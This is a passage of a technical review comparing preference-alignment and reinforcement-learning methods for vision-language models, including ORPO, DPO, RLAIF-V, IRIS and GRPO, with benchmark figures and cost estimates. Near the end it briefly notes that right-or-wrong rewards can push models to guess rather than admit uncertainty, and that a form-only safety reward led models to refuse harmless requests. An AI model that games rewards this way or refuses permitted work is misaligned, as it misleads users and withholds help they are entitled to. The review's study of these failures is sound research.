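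*Visual Question and Answering Preference Alignment with ORPO and DPO*, a Stanford course project by Grover and de Bruijn that was not peer reviewed, tested ORPO directly on a VLM. The project fine-tuned BLIP, a small, older model for answering questions about images, on almost 5,000 pairs. One pass over the data took 2 minutes 6 seconds with SFT, 3 minutes 9 seconds with DPO and 2 minutes 21 seconds with ORPO. Ten passes of ORPO therefore took about 24 minutes, compared with 53 minutes for ten passes of SFT followed by ten of DPO.

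Stopping DPO earlier would have removed much of that advantage. Its evaluation loss was lowest after one or two passes, and ending there would have cut the two-stage total to about 27 minutes. The results also don't show which method gives better answers. No model matched any reference answer exactly, and the AI judge, which assessed only about 100 examples, accepted 9% of ORPO's answers and 4–6% of DPO's.

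Merging the stages also changes what data a developer needs. LLaVA-RLHF used about 220,000 examples for SFT and only 10,000 comparisons. ORPO's preference term requires a rejected answer for every example it uses, so a developer who wants to keep the breadth of ordinary SFT has to find a cheap source of rejected answers or apply the term to only part of the data.

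## The case for replacing human annotators with model feedback

Preference training costs little once the pairs exist, but someone has to decide which answer in each pair is better. For MM-RLHF, that took more than 50 annotators two months. A developer can instead have a model label the pairs, an approach called AI feedback. Its supporters keep the preference pairs and the DPO loss but remove the human labeling.

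Human labels have a drawback besides wages. They cover the mistakes of the models that wrote the answers, and the next model may make different ones. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the public version of the RLHF-V dataset, which their group had built earlier. It contains answers from five VLMs but none from LLaVA-1.5-7B. They also compared VLMs' scores on the eight question categories of MMHal-Bench. The correlation between the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and Muffin, which wrote the largest share of the answers, was −0.09, so a category that was hard for one was not reliably hard for the other. When the model changes, a developer who relies on human annotators has to pay for new labels, while a labeling model can judge the new answers immediately.

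### Labels from a stronger proprietary model

The simplest version uses the best available model as the annotator. For the VLFeedback dataset, GPT-4V rated answers from 12 VLMs to more than 80,000 instructions. It judged the answers on helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. Training Qwen-VL-Chat on these ratings with DPO produced the VLM Silkie.

Yu and colleagues found hallucinated objects in 40.4% of Qwen-VL-Chat's responses on Object HalBench and 27.1% of Silkie's. On MHumanEval, the rates were 61.0% and 54.1%. General ability hardly changed, with Qwen-VL-Chat scoring 34.5 and Silkie 33.6 on MMStar, a set of 1,500 difficult multiple-choice questions.

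This approach requires the developer to pay for every judgment, and it only works while a stronger model exists to learn from. VLFeedback also pairs answers from different models, which creates the style bias described earlier for reward models.

### How RLAIF-V labels answers

RLAIF-V replaces GPT-4V with an open VLM that may be no stronger than the policy. Such a model judges whole answers poorly, so the method gives it an easier task.

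1. **Sample.** The policy writes several answers to the same image and prompt, with the same settings and different random seeds. They share a style because they come from one model.
2. **Split.** A text-only language model breaks each answer into short factual claims and leaves out opinions.
3. **Ask.** The language model turns each claim into a yes/no question. The labeler, a VLM, looks at the image and gives a probability for "yes" and one for "no".
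4. **Count.** The labeler rejects a claim if "no" is more probable than "yes". The score of an answer is minus the number of rejected claims.
5. **Pair.** Any two answers with different scores can form a preference pair. To save training time, the method keeps at most two pairs per prompt, chosen at random.
6. **Repeat.** DPO trains the policy on the pairs. The updated policy then answers a new set of prompts, and the labeler scores those answers.

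Suppose the photograph shows a red motorcycle by a brick wall, with a black helmet on the seat and nobody riding it. The policy writes two answers, and the labeler returns these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Claim | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The motorcycle is red | 0.96 | 0.03 | accepted |
| A | It stands by a brick wall | 0.90 | 0.08 | accepted |
| A | A woman is riding it | 0.07 | 0.91 | rejected |
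| A | A helmet hangs from the handlebar | 0.35 | 0.60 | rejected |
| B | The motorcycle is red | 0.96 | 0.03 | accepted |
| B | Nobody is riding it | 0.88 | 0.10 | accepted |
| B | There is a blue helmet on the seat | 0.55 | 0.41 | accepted |

Answer A scores −2 and answer B scores 0, so B becomes the preferred answer. The labeler missed the error in the helmet's color, but the label is still right because A has more errors.

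The score uses the number of rejected claims rather than their share. If answer A added four true but trivial claims, its share would fall from 50% to 25%, but it would still contain both errors. In a comparison in the *RLAIF-V* supplement, people agreed with 96.7% of the pairs made using the number and 83.3% of those made using the share. After training, 13.3% of responses on Object HalBench had a hallucination when the pairs were made using the number, compared with 27.1% when they were made using the share.

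Counting wrong claims favors shorter answers, because they make fewer claims. The researchers therefore dropped pairs with very short preferred answers until the preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average.

### What RLAIF-V achieved

Yu and colleagues ran four rounds with 4,000 prompts each. In one experiment, LLaVA-NeXT, a 34B model, labeled answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the other, the 12B model OmniLMM labeled its own answers. Lower is better in the first three rows, which give the percentage of answers with hallucinations, and higher is better in the last two.

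| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | with RLAIF-V | OmniLMM 12B | with RLAIF-V | 34B labeler | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench | 54.5 | 10.5 | 19.4 | 4.5 | 12.6 | 13.6 |
| MHumanEval | 67.1 | 44.5 | 52.7 | 35.6 | 53.4 | 45.9 |
| MMHal-Bench | 63.5 | 32.3 | 36.5 | 32.3 | 34.4 | 28.1 |
| AMBER yes/no questions (F1) | 77.7 | 84.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| MMStar | 33.3 | 35.4 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 51.6 | 50.4 |

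The 7B policy hallucinated less than its labeler on the first three tests. This is possible because the labeler only had to check one claim at a time, which is easier than writing a long description without mistakes. But the policy did not gain the labeler's general ability and stayed 16 points behind it on MMStar.

The reduction is largest for objects. The rate fell by four fifths on Object HalBench and by about a third on MHumanEval, which also includes errors about positions, numbers and attributes. The policy does not seem to have improved by leaving things out, since its coverage on AMBER was 50.4%, compared with 50.1% for the original model, according to figures collected in *IRIS* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026).

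### Which parts of RLAIF-V mattered

Splitting answers into claims made a large difference. The next table compares LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on equal amounts of data from different sources. Before training, its Object HalBench rate was 54.5% and its AMBER accuracy was 73.5%.

| Source of the pairs | Pairs people agreed with | Object HalBench (lower is better) | AMBER accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
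| VLFeedback, labeled by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% | 72.8% |
| RLAIF-V, 34B labeler | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |
| RLAIF-V, 12B labeler | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
| 34B labeler scoring whole answers | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |

When the 34B model scored whole answers, training on its labels produced almost no improvement. Splitting the answers and scoring the parts separately raised the labels' agreement with human judgments by 30 points and cut the hallucination rate by more than half.

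The agreement figures look better than they are because Yu and colleagues counted a pair as correct even when people judged the two answers equally good. The percentages for RLAIF-V are also consistent with a sample as small as 30 pairs (29, 27 and 20 correct).

Human agreement with the labels also does not fully explain the results, since people agreed with slightly more of GPT-4V's labels than of the 12B labeler's, but the 12B labeler's produced the better policy. This is probably because VLFeedback's answers came from 12 other models, while RLAIF-V's came from the policy itself.

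Another experiment supports this explanation. The researchers trained on three kinds of preference pairs, all using prompts from the RLHF-V dataset. The original pairs, with human corrections, gave a hallucination rate of 28.5% on Object HalBench. Pairs in which both answers came from the policy gave 10.1%. When the researchers kept the policy's rejected answers but used the human-corrected texts as the preferred ones, the rate was 25.7%, even though those texts were more accurate. The researchers suggest that the policy learned superficial differences between human-edited text and its own.

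In the first version of the paper, Yu and colleagues also compared repeated feedback with one-time feedback on the 12B model. The policy soon stopped improving when they collected pairs only once, but with new pairs in each round it continued to reduce object hallucinations and to win more comparisons against GPT-4V. They published this result as a chart without exact figures.

### Rejected answers made on purpose

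A developer can avoid judging answers by adding an error to a good one. If the original says the motorcycle is red and the altered copy says it is blue, the developer already knows the original is better. POVID and HA-DPO, two methods from 2023 and 2024, build preference pairs in roughly this way, by distorting the image or editing the answer.

POVID and HA-DPO need less judgment, but not necessarily less outside help. Yu and colleagues list a rule as the source of feedback for both methods, while Li and colleagues list GPT-4V for POVID's 17,000 examples and GPT-4 for HA-DPO's 6,000. Both descriptions can be true, because a rule can determine the label while a proprietary model edits the text.

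In tests by Yu and colleagues, POVID reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on Object HalBench only from 54.5% to 48.1% and left its rate on MHumanEval unchanged, at about 67%. But it raised the F1 score on AMBER's yes/no questions from 77.7 to 87.4, above RLAIF-V's 84.5. Learning to reject invented errors may help a model answer direct questions about them without changing the errors it makes in its own descriptions.

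HA-DPO reached 39.9% on Object HalBench in the same tests, but Li and colleagues report 54.0%, so its benefit there is uncertain. These methods may work best as a supplement, since adding HA-DPO's pairs to RLAIF-V's reduced hallucination more than using RLAIF-V's pairs alone.

### Feedback from the model itself

OmniLMM labeled its own answers without a stronger VLM, but it had some outside help with text. The researchers used Llama 3 70B, a much larger language model, to write examples of claim splitting and question writing, then trained an 8B model for those two tasks.

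Smaller models can also learn from labeling their own answers, but a poor labeling format can make them much less accurate. In the first version of *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B judge its own answers. When it split each answer into claims and judged them separately, its hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 53.6% to 39.5%, and its accuracy on AMBER rose from 73.5% to 77.4%. When it gave each answer one overall score, the hallucination rate fell only to 48.4%, and accuracy dropped to 54.5%.

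IRIS goes further and asks the model no questions at all. It uses the reward from the DPO derivation, the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on 5,700 examples from the RLHF-V dataset. The model then wrote five answers to each prompt and scored them as follows:

$$S = r_{\text{image}} - \gamma\,\max\big(0,\; r_{\text{text}} - r_{\text{image}}\big)$$

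Here $r_{\text{image}}$ is the average log-ratio per token between the current model and its predecessor with the image as input, and $r_{\text{text}}$ is the same quantity without the image. The constant $\gamma$ is 0.7. An answer with $r_{\text{image}}$ = 0.3 and $r_{\text{text}}$ = 0.1 scores 0.3. If $r_{\text{text}}$ is 0.5, the score falls to 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.16, because the answer's likelihood has risen more without the image than with it. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one. Training uses DPO with an image term and an anchor like those in mDPO.

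After two rounds, the 7B model's Object HalBench rate fell from 54.7% to 8.7%, and its AMBER coverage rose slightly. The MMHal-Bench rate fell much less, from 59% to 50%. The table separates the effect of the first fine-tuning on the Object HalBench rate from that of the self-made pairs.

| Version | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pairs, no fine-tuning first | 43.3% | 31.0% | 27.3% |
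| Own pairs, no fine-tuning first | 43.3% | 23.6% | 18.3% |
| Human pairs, fine-tuning first | 24.0% | 19.0% | 17.3% |
| Own pairs, fine-tuning first | 24.0% | 17.3% | 8.6% |

The model's own pairs worked better than the human ones, especially in the second round. But IRIS still relies on human labels, because the examples for the first fine-tuning come from a dataset of human corrections. The first round then scores each answer by how much that fine-tuning raised its probability, which extends the human signal to new answers.

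Other tests in the paper raise doubts about how much the scoring contributes. With ordinary DPO on the self-made pairs, 30.7% of responses on AMBER contained hallucinations, more than the 25.5% after fine-tuning alone. Adding the image term reduced this to 10.4%. In the first round, ranking answers by $r_{\text{text}}$, which ignores the image, worked about as well as ranking them by the full score (17.9% and 17.3% on Object HalBench). The full score had a clear advantage only in the second round (8.6% against 15.2%). A comparison with randomly ordered pairs would have helped, since random pairs produced more than half of the improvement in the experiment with the label-free reward model.

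"Self-rewarding" can also mean a score from several small tools. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarded Multimodal Coherent Reasoning Across Diverse Visual Domains*, trained Qwen2.5-VL with a variant of GRPO and a reward made of five signals:

- how close the reasoning is in meaning to the final answer
- how many words the two share
- how little the reasoning repeats itself
- how well the things it mentions match regions of the image
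- whether each step follows from the one before

Separate frozen models, including an object detector and a model that checks whether one sentence implies another, compute most of these. The average over six benchmarks rose from 70.7 to 74.6 for the 3B model and from 74.8 to 81.4 for the 7B model.

Those are large gains for a reward that never checks whether an answer is correct. Only one of the five signals uses the image. The reasoning "a woman is sitting on the motorcycle, so the rider is a woman" would score well on the other four. The method also samples several answers at test time and uses the reward to choose among them, so part of the improvement may come from this selection rather than training.

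### Two models that judge each other

*Beyond Reward Scoring* (Zou, Hong et al., 2026) divides the work between two copies of the same VLM, a Generator and a Critic. Its method, PrefMind, starts with a pair of answers labeled by humans. The Critic writes a critique and picks the better answer. The Generator reads the critique and makes its own choice, and then the Critic reconsiders its pick. Each choice earns 1 point if it matches the human label and loses 1 if it does not, with adjustments for correcting or causing a mistake. If the Generator's choice and the Critic's revised choice are both right, the Generator tries to improve on the preferred answer, and the Critic compares the new version with the old one to decide the Generator's reward.

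PrefMind trained on 39,369 human-labeled pairs and used model feedback only for the new answers, so it does not replace annotators. The table gives the average score over eight tests of safety, open-ended help and general ability. GPT-4.1 graded the tests that needed a judge.

| Qwen3-VL size | Before training | DPO | PPO | GRPO | PrefMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 56.9 | 60.4 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 59.3 |
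| 4B | 70.9 | 70.7 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| 8B | 72.9 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 71.3 | 76.4 |

PrefMind did best at the two larger sizes. Using two separate models mattered, because a single 4B model that alternated between the roles gained only 0.4 points, compared with 2.4 for the pair. The value of the discussion is less clear. During training, the Critic's revised choices were less accurate than its first ones, so the Generator's comments sometimes led it to change a correct choice to a wrong one.

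The arrangement also loses most of the savings from a shorter pipeline. Each of the two trained models has its own frozen reference model. By the accounting used for LLaVA-RLHF, full training at 8B would take 288 GB of memory, the same as PPO with four 8B models.

### Whether the labeler's errors reach the policy

Critics of AI feedback argue that a policy will learn its labeler's mistakes. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) contends that existing annotation methods add hallucinations to the training samples and may make the model hallucinate more. In the motorcycle example, the preferred answer describes a black helmet as blue, and DPO may make that claim more probable.

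A proprietary labeler does not remove the problem. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4V consistently misjudged which objects were present and how many there were. For their own benchmark, they gave the judge long, human-checked descriptions of the images instead of the images themselves.

Supporters can reply that DPO learns from the differences between two answers, so if both wrongly mention a blue helmet, the error does not affect which one is preferred. Li and colleagues argue more generally that training can progress as long as the labels are right more often than not.

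This reply is weakest for self-labeling, where the errors are not random. If a model always misidentifies the helmet as blue, every answer it samples will contain that error, and it will also answer "yes" when asked whether the helmet is blue, so no pair will correct the mistake. Self-labeling can fix errors that a model makes only some of the time, which may be why OmniLMM improved so much on objects while 35.6% of its answers on MHumanEval still contained a hallucination.

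*Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data* proposes training a classifier to mark each answer as hallucinated or clean, so that only clean answers can be preferred. This method reduced the hallucination rate of LLaVA-1.5-7B by 50.8% on MMHal-Bench and 79.5% on Object HalBench. RLAIF-V reduced the same model's rates by 49% and 81%. The two papers may have measured the original model differently, but the similar results suggest that errors in the preferred answers did little to limit RLAIF-V's performance on these tests.

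### Whether models can judge fine differences

MM-RLHF relied on people because GPT-4o was much worse than they were at comparing answers that differed only in small details. The best counterargument is that the same 34B model's agreement rose from 66.7% to 96.7% when it judged one claim at a time, so the difficulty may lie more in comparing long texts than in seeing the details. People also find long texts hard to compare, which is partly why Yu and colleagues had annotators correct answers for RLHF-V instead of ranking them.

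RLAIF-V addresses only part of the concern raised in MM-RLHF. It never pairs two answers with the same number of rejected claims, which excludes many close comparisons before agreement is measured. It also counts all errors equally, although inventing a rider is worse than getting the color of a helmet wrong. Because it discards opinions and checks only facts, it provides no labels for helpfulness or safety, which MM-RLHF's annotators also judged.

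### Compute in place of wages

RLAIF-V moves most of the cost from wages to computing. On a machine with eight A100 GPUs, sampling and labeling answers took 48 hours for the 7B model, and training took 6 hours. For the 12B model, these steps took 50 and 8 hours. Sampling and labeling therefore took up 86% to 89% of the total time.

RLAIF-V's 48 hours of labeling amount to 384 GPU-hours, which would cost about $3,000 at $7.80 per GPU-hour. Sun and colleagues paid people $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons. At any lower GPU price, RLAIF-V's labeling costs less in total, and it can produce as many as 32,000 pairs from 16,000 prompts, with up to two pairs per prompt. Li and colleagues estimate that IRIS cuts the cost of preparing data by a further factor of about 40, because scoring an answer takes only a few passes through the model and no separate labeler.

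Developers must pay for new labels with each new policy, unless the old preference pairs still help. Yu and colleagues found that pairs from OmniLMM's first round also reduced hallucinations in four other VLMs, in some cases by more than in OmniLMM itself. This result weakens the claim that each model needs labels for its own mistakes, but it also lets a developer spread the cost of one labeling run over several models.

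## The case for reinforcement learning with checkable answers and no value model

RLAIF-V needed a labeling model because no simple program can determine which of two long descriptions is more accurate. Answers to many questions about images are easier to grade. If the answer to "How many motorcycles are in the photograph?" is three, a few lines of code can mark any reply right or wrong. Supporters of checkable answers propose dropping the learned reward and the value model while still training the policy on fresh samples of its own output, which DPO does not do.

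The approach spread after DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model from early 2025, performed well with rewards based on checkable answers. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) describes how research on VLM reasoning then shifted from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

### Rewards that a program can compute

A verifiable reward comes from checking an answer against a known result or rule. In the simplest form, which *MM-Zero* (2026) sets out for VLMs, a correct answer earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *SFT or RL?*, used four rules:

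- **Counting:** the digit has to match the known number.
- **Multiple choice:** the letter has to match the correct option.
- **Mathematics:** a program checks whether the expression is equivalent to the reference answer.
- **Locating an object:** the policy gives the coordinates of a box, and the reward is the area it shares with the correct box divided by the area the two cover together. Two boxes of 100 square units that share 60 cover 140 in total, so the reward is 0.43.

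The reward was 0 if the program could not find a valid answer in the text. This also taught the policy to use the required format. Yu and colleagues used a separate reward term for format, weighted 0.1, with accuracy weighted 0.9.

### How a group replaces the value model

Where PPO compares the outcome with the value model's prediction, GRPO compares it with the average reward of a group. The policy answers the same prompt $G$ times, and the advantage of answer $i$, with reward $r_i$, is

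$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy counts the motorcycles eight times and gets the number right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The rarer outcome always has the advantage with the larger magnitude. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about 2.65.

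Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{u_1+\dots+u_G}{G}\Big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$$u_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big)$$

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\phi(y_{i,t}\mid I,x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid I,x,y_{i,<t})}$$

Here $u_i$ is the contribution of answer $y_i$, averaged over its tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of that answer, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the policy that generated the answers. The ratio $\rho$ starts at 1 and changes as developers make several updates from one batch. With $\epsilon$ = 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a correct answer increases the objective only until the token is 1.2 times as probable as before, and lowering the probability of a token in a wrong answer increases it only until the token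 is 0.8 times as probable. The last term is the usual drift penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the scale of the reward irrelevant. If all eight answers follow the format, Yu and colleagues' rewards of 1.0 and 0.1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0. The division can also amplify noise in a learned reward, a problem that rewards of exactly 1 or 0 avoid. If a reward model scores seven answers at 0.50 and one at 0.51, that one gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single correct answer among eight, even if the difference is noise.

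GRPO has no value model to distinguish one part of an answer from another, so it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. It therefore penalizes every step of a sound chain of reasoning that ends in a slip, and rewards every step of a bad chain that ends in a lucky guess. *RECAP* (2026) keeps the rest of GRPO but varies the advantage between tokens according to how the model's attention returns to the image.

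### Groups that give no signal

If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Developers add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.) Such a group contributes only the drift penalty, although the policy had to generate all eight answers.

If a policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the chance that all eight answers in a group are correct or all eight are wrong is $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is under 1% at $p$ = 0.5 and about 10% at $p$ = 0.25, but 66% at either 0.05 or 0.95. Training pushes $p$ towards 1, so the problem grows as the policy improves.

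In *VL-Rethinker* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025), about 40% of the questions gave a training signal for Qwen2.5-VL-72B at the start, and fewer than 20% did after 256 updates. At 20%, the policy writes 40 answers for each group of eight that gives a signal. *Skywork R1V2* (2025) reports that the share of samples giving a signal fell from about 60% to under 40%.

Wang and colleagues responded with selective sample replay. They discard every answer whose advantage $A$ is zero and fill the gaps in the batch with earlier answers from a buffer, which they empty after every 1,024 questions to keep the answers recent. An answer's chance of selection is proportional to $|A|^\alpha$, so at $\alpha$ = 1 each correct answer in the example above is three times as likely to be replayed as each wrong one. With two correct answers and six wrong ones, half the replayed answers from that group would be correct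 on average.

They also added forced rethinking. During some rollouts, they appended a phrase that prompts the policy to check its work, then let it continue. If the final answer was correct, the policy also learned to imitate the whole text. The table shows what each step contributed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The last column averages the scores on five reasoning benchmarks, including the two in the other columns.

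| Training | MathVision | MathVerse | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1 | 46.3 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 26.0 | 51.4 | 42.7 |
| GRPO without zero-advantage answers | 28.5 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| with replay | 29.8 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| with replay and forced rethinking | 32.3 | 54.2 | 46.6 |

Plain GRPO accounts for less than half of the 7-point gain. It also overfitted, and its performance eventually fell during training. The recipe that worked is therefore more complicated than the formula, though it still needs no value model or reward model.

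The 7B model was trained on about 16,000 questions and the 72B model on about 20,000, selected from 38,870 to suit each model's ability. With eight answers per question and up to three passes over the data, the 7B run required up to 384,000 rollouts. The 72B model's MathVision score rose from 38.1 to 44.9 and its MathVerse score from 57.2 to 63.5.

### What is left to pay for

By the accounting used earlier, GRPO with a rule-based reward needs the same amount of memory as DPO. At 7B, it needs 126 GB with a reference model, half of what PPO needs, or 112 GB if the developer drops the drift penalty, which makes the reference model unnecessary. At 72B, it needs 1,296 GB with a reference model and 1,152 GB without one, compared with 2,592 GB for PPO.

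Unlike DPO, GRPO also has to generate text during training. The training library described in *torchtune* (2026) runs generation in separate software and sends it updated weights. A separate 16-bit copy of a 7B policy adds 14 GB, not counting the cache for the answers. GRPO also can't save memory by computing the reference probabilities in advance, as DPO can, because the reference model has to process new answers in every batch.

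VL-Rethinker has no drift penalty. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a 3B model, adding one raised scores on two mathematics tests, from 33.5 to 34.4 on MathVerse and from 15.6 to 18.8 on DynaMath, but lowered the score on a logic test by half a point. Omitting the penalty saves one ninth of the memory, but that may not be worth the lower mathematics scores, especially given the collapses of DAPO described earlier.

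Without the value and reward models, almost all the computation is for the rollouts. The policy generates each one, the reference model processes it, and the update processes it again. All three steps take more computation as the group gets larger. Chen and colleagues sampled four answers to each of 25,195 questions, or about 100,000 in total. *Shuffle-R1* (Zhu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) sampled 16 answers to each of 512 questions at every step. Over 150 steps, that makes about 1.2 million rollouts, nearly five times as many as in LLaVA-RLHF.

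### Making rollouts cheaper

Zhu and colleagues reduced the waste by choosing which sampled answers to learn from. Their method ranks the answers by advantage and pairs the highest with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. It keeps the four pairs with the widest gaps, so the policy learns from eight of the 16 answers. If four of the 16 are correct, the method keeps all four and four wrong ones. It then builds each training batch by repeated sampling that favors pairs with large advantages.

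On eight 80 GB GPUs, it reached GRPO's accuracy in about half the steps and about 60% of the time. Running it for the same number of steps as GRPO took 4–8% longer but gave a better model. After training on 2,100 geometry problems, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 47.9% on new ones, compared with 42.6% for GRPO and 25.8% before training.

The pairing matters more than the reduction in the number of answers. Keeping eight randomly chosen answers gave 43.5%, and keeping only those with the highest advantages gave 41.3%. Keeping only those with the lowest advantages gave 23.4%, which is worse than no training.

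Reducing the number of visual tokens helps less here. *Language-Guided Token Compression with Reinforcement Learning in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports removing up to 66.7% of them, which cut computation by up to 54.2% with an average accuracy loss of 0.7%, but those figures are for a finished model answering questions. Most of the time in a rollout goes into writing the answer rather than reading the image, so pruning would mainly speed up the scoring and the updates. It would also introduce the mismatch between training and use described earlier. According to *Visual Token Routing* (2026), most pruning methods also require developers to set the number or share of tokens to keep by hand. A setting that suits a simple photograph may remove the detail needed for a counting question.

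In ordinary GRPO, as *DORA* (2026) explains, a step cannot begin until every rollout of the previous step is complete, so one very long answer can leave most of the GPUs idle. Systems with asynchronous generation avoid this wait by training on answers from a slightly older policy, and developers set a limit $K$ on how many versions old the answers can be.

That limit can be high. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a setup with four H200 GPUs, two for generating answers and two for training, in which answers could be up to 1,024 updates old. Plain GRPO works poorly with old answers. In *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026), a 1.7B model trained on answers 128 updates old solved 35.3% of problems on the first attempt with plain GRPO and 59.0% with a version designed for old answers. Without such a correction, the accuracy lost to asynchronous generation could outweigh the gain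 in speed. All three papers worked with text-only models, whose long answers make waiting a bigger problem than it is for most VLMs.

### Whether the SFT stage can go too

Wang et al. and Zhu et al. applied reinforcement learning without first training their models on written examples of reasoning. Zhu et al. used 30,000 questions to raise the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on six benchmarks from 57.4 to 64.7. But both groups started from instruction-tuned models, which the developer had already put through general SFT. Their results therefore support dropping an extra stage of SFT on reasoning, but they don't support dropping the general SFT that begins the RLHF pipeline.

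Chen and colleagues make the strongest argument that the extra SFT stage does harm. They had DeepSeek-R1 generate reasoning for questions about images, using captions by GPT-4o because it could not process the images themselves. They used 25,000 of these texts for SFT and then applied GRPO, on eight H100 GPUs. The table shows the average score on six mathematics and logic benchmarks.

| Starting model | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO |
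|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, instruction-tuned | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, base version | 30.7 | 25.7 |

In a further test on a 3B model, as few as 5,000 SFT examples lowered the final score. Models with SFT started reinforcement learning with a higher reward than those without it (about 0.20 against 0.05) but finished with a lower one (about 0.35 against 0.5). Chen and colleagues conclude that SFT taught the models to imitate the look of reasoning, including hesitations and false self-corrections, and limited their exploration during reinforcement learning. The model with the most SFT also wrote the longest answers, which increases the compute needed for rollouts.

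Yu and colleagues found the opposite with four Qwen models. They used about 50,000 examples for SFT and 30,000 questions for reinforcement learning, all from the same sources. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | SFT, then GRPO | DAPO | SFT, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 34.7 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
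| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 51.2 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

SFT beat GRPO on the three weaker models, and running SFT before GRPO improved the result in every case but one. The benefit shrank as the starting model got stronger. SFT with 2,000 examples matched reinforcement learning with 20,000 questions.

Both studies include Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and SFT alone lowered its average score by 10.2 points in one and raised it by 8.1 in the other. The most likely reason is that the example texts differed. Yu and colleagues took theirs from larger Qwen models that were given the images, and kept only those with the right answer. Chen and colleagues took theirs from a text-only model of another family and, for the 25,000-example set, chose the texts to which two small Qwen models assigned the lowest probability. Yu and colleagues warn that examples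 very unlike the model's own writing can badly damage its ability to generalize.

The groups without signal explain the pattern across model sizes. When a weak model gets every answer wrong, there is nothing to reinforce, and SFT gives it some correct answers to start from. *DriveJudge* (2026) reports this failure in a VLM that ranks the planned paths of self-driving cars. Without SFT, the reward levelled off early and at a much lower level than with SFT.

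Research on text-only models raises a related doubt about how much reinforcement learning can add. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes some experiments in which reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the first attempt, but the original model caught up when both models had many attempts. This would suggest that the training makes correct answers more frequent without adding new abilities. But the survey also cites work in which trained models found solutions that the original never produced.

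Skipping the extra SFT therefore does little harm to a strong instruction-tuned model and can even help. With a weak model, it saves a stage but gives a worse result. Developers who keep the stage can make it short, since *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that early SFT checkpoints are better starting points for reinforcement learning than later ones.

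### What a checkable answer leaves out

Nearly all of these gains are in mathematics, science, charts and counting. RLHF was meant to teach a model what people want, and checking whether it counted motorcycles correctly measures very little of that. If all eight answers give the right number but three are rude, all eight earn the same reward, so the policy learns nothing about tone.

A right-or-wrong reward can make a model less honest. If a question about the parked motorcycle with no rider offers "man" and "woman" as options, and the answer key contains one of the two, a guess earns 0.5 on average. Saying that the image does not show a rider earns 0 unless the key allows that answer. Safety training has a similar problem. Yao and colleagues' form-only reward led VLMs to refuse harmless requests.

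Zhu and colleagues' training raised the score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and hallucination, from 65.2 to 71.0, although none of their rewards targeted hallucination. Human preferences can serve as checkable answers when the model's task is to choose rather than to write. In *DriveJudge*, the reward depends on whether the model ranks two paths as people did. But those labels come from annotators, so the cost of human labeling remains.

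Even within mathematics, a rising reward doesn't guarantee a better model. When Yu and colleagues trained with GRPO on 5,000 or 10,000 questions, the reward kept increasing while accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. The checker graded every answer correctly, but the policy was learning something specific to the training questions.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that each task needs its own rules, and that rules for open-ended tasks can give oversimplified or misleading signals. Chen and colleagues used a learned reward model for open-ended questions. This raised scores on three mathematics tests by 1.5 to 3.7 points over rules alone, but it loses the saving from doing without a reward model.

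### Checking a description clause by clause

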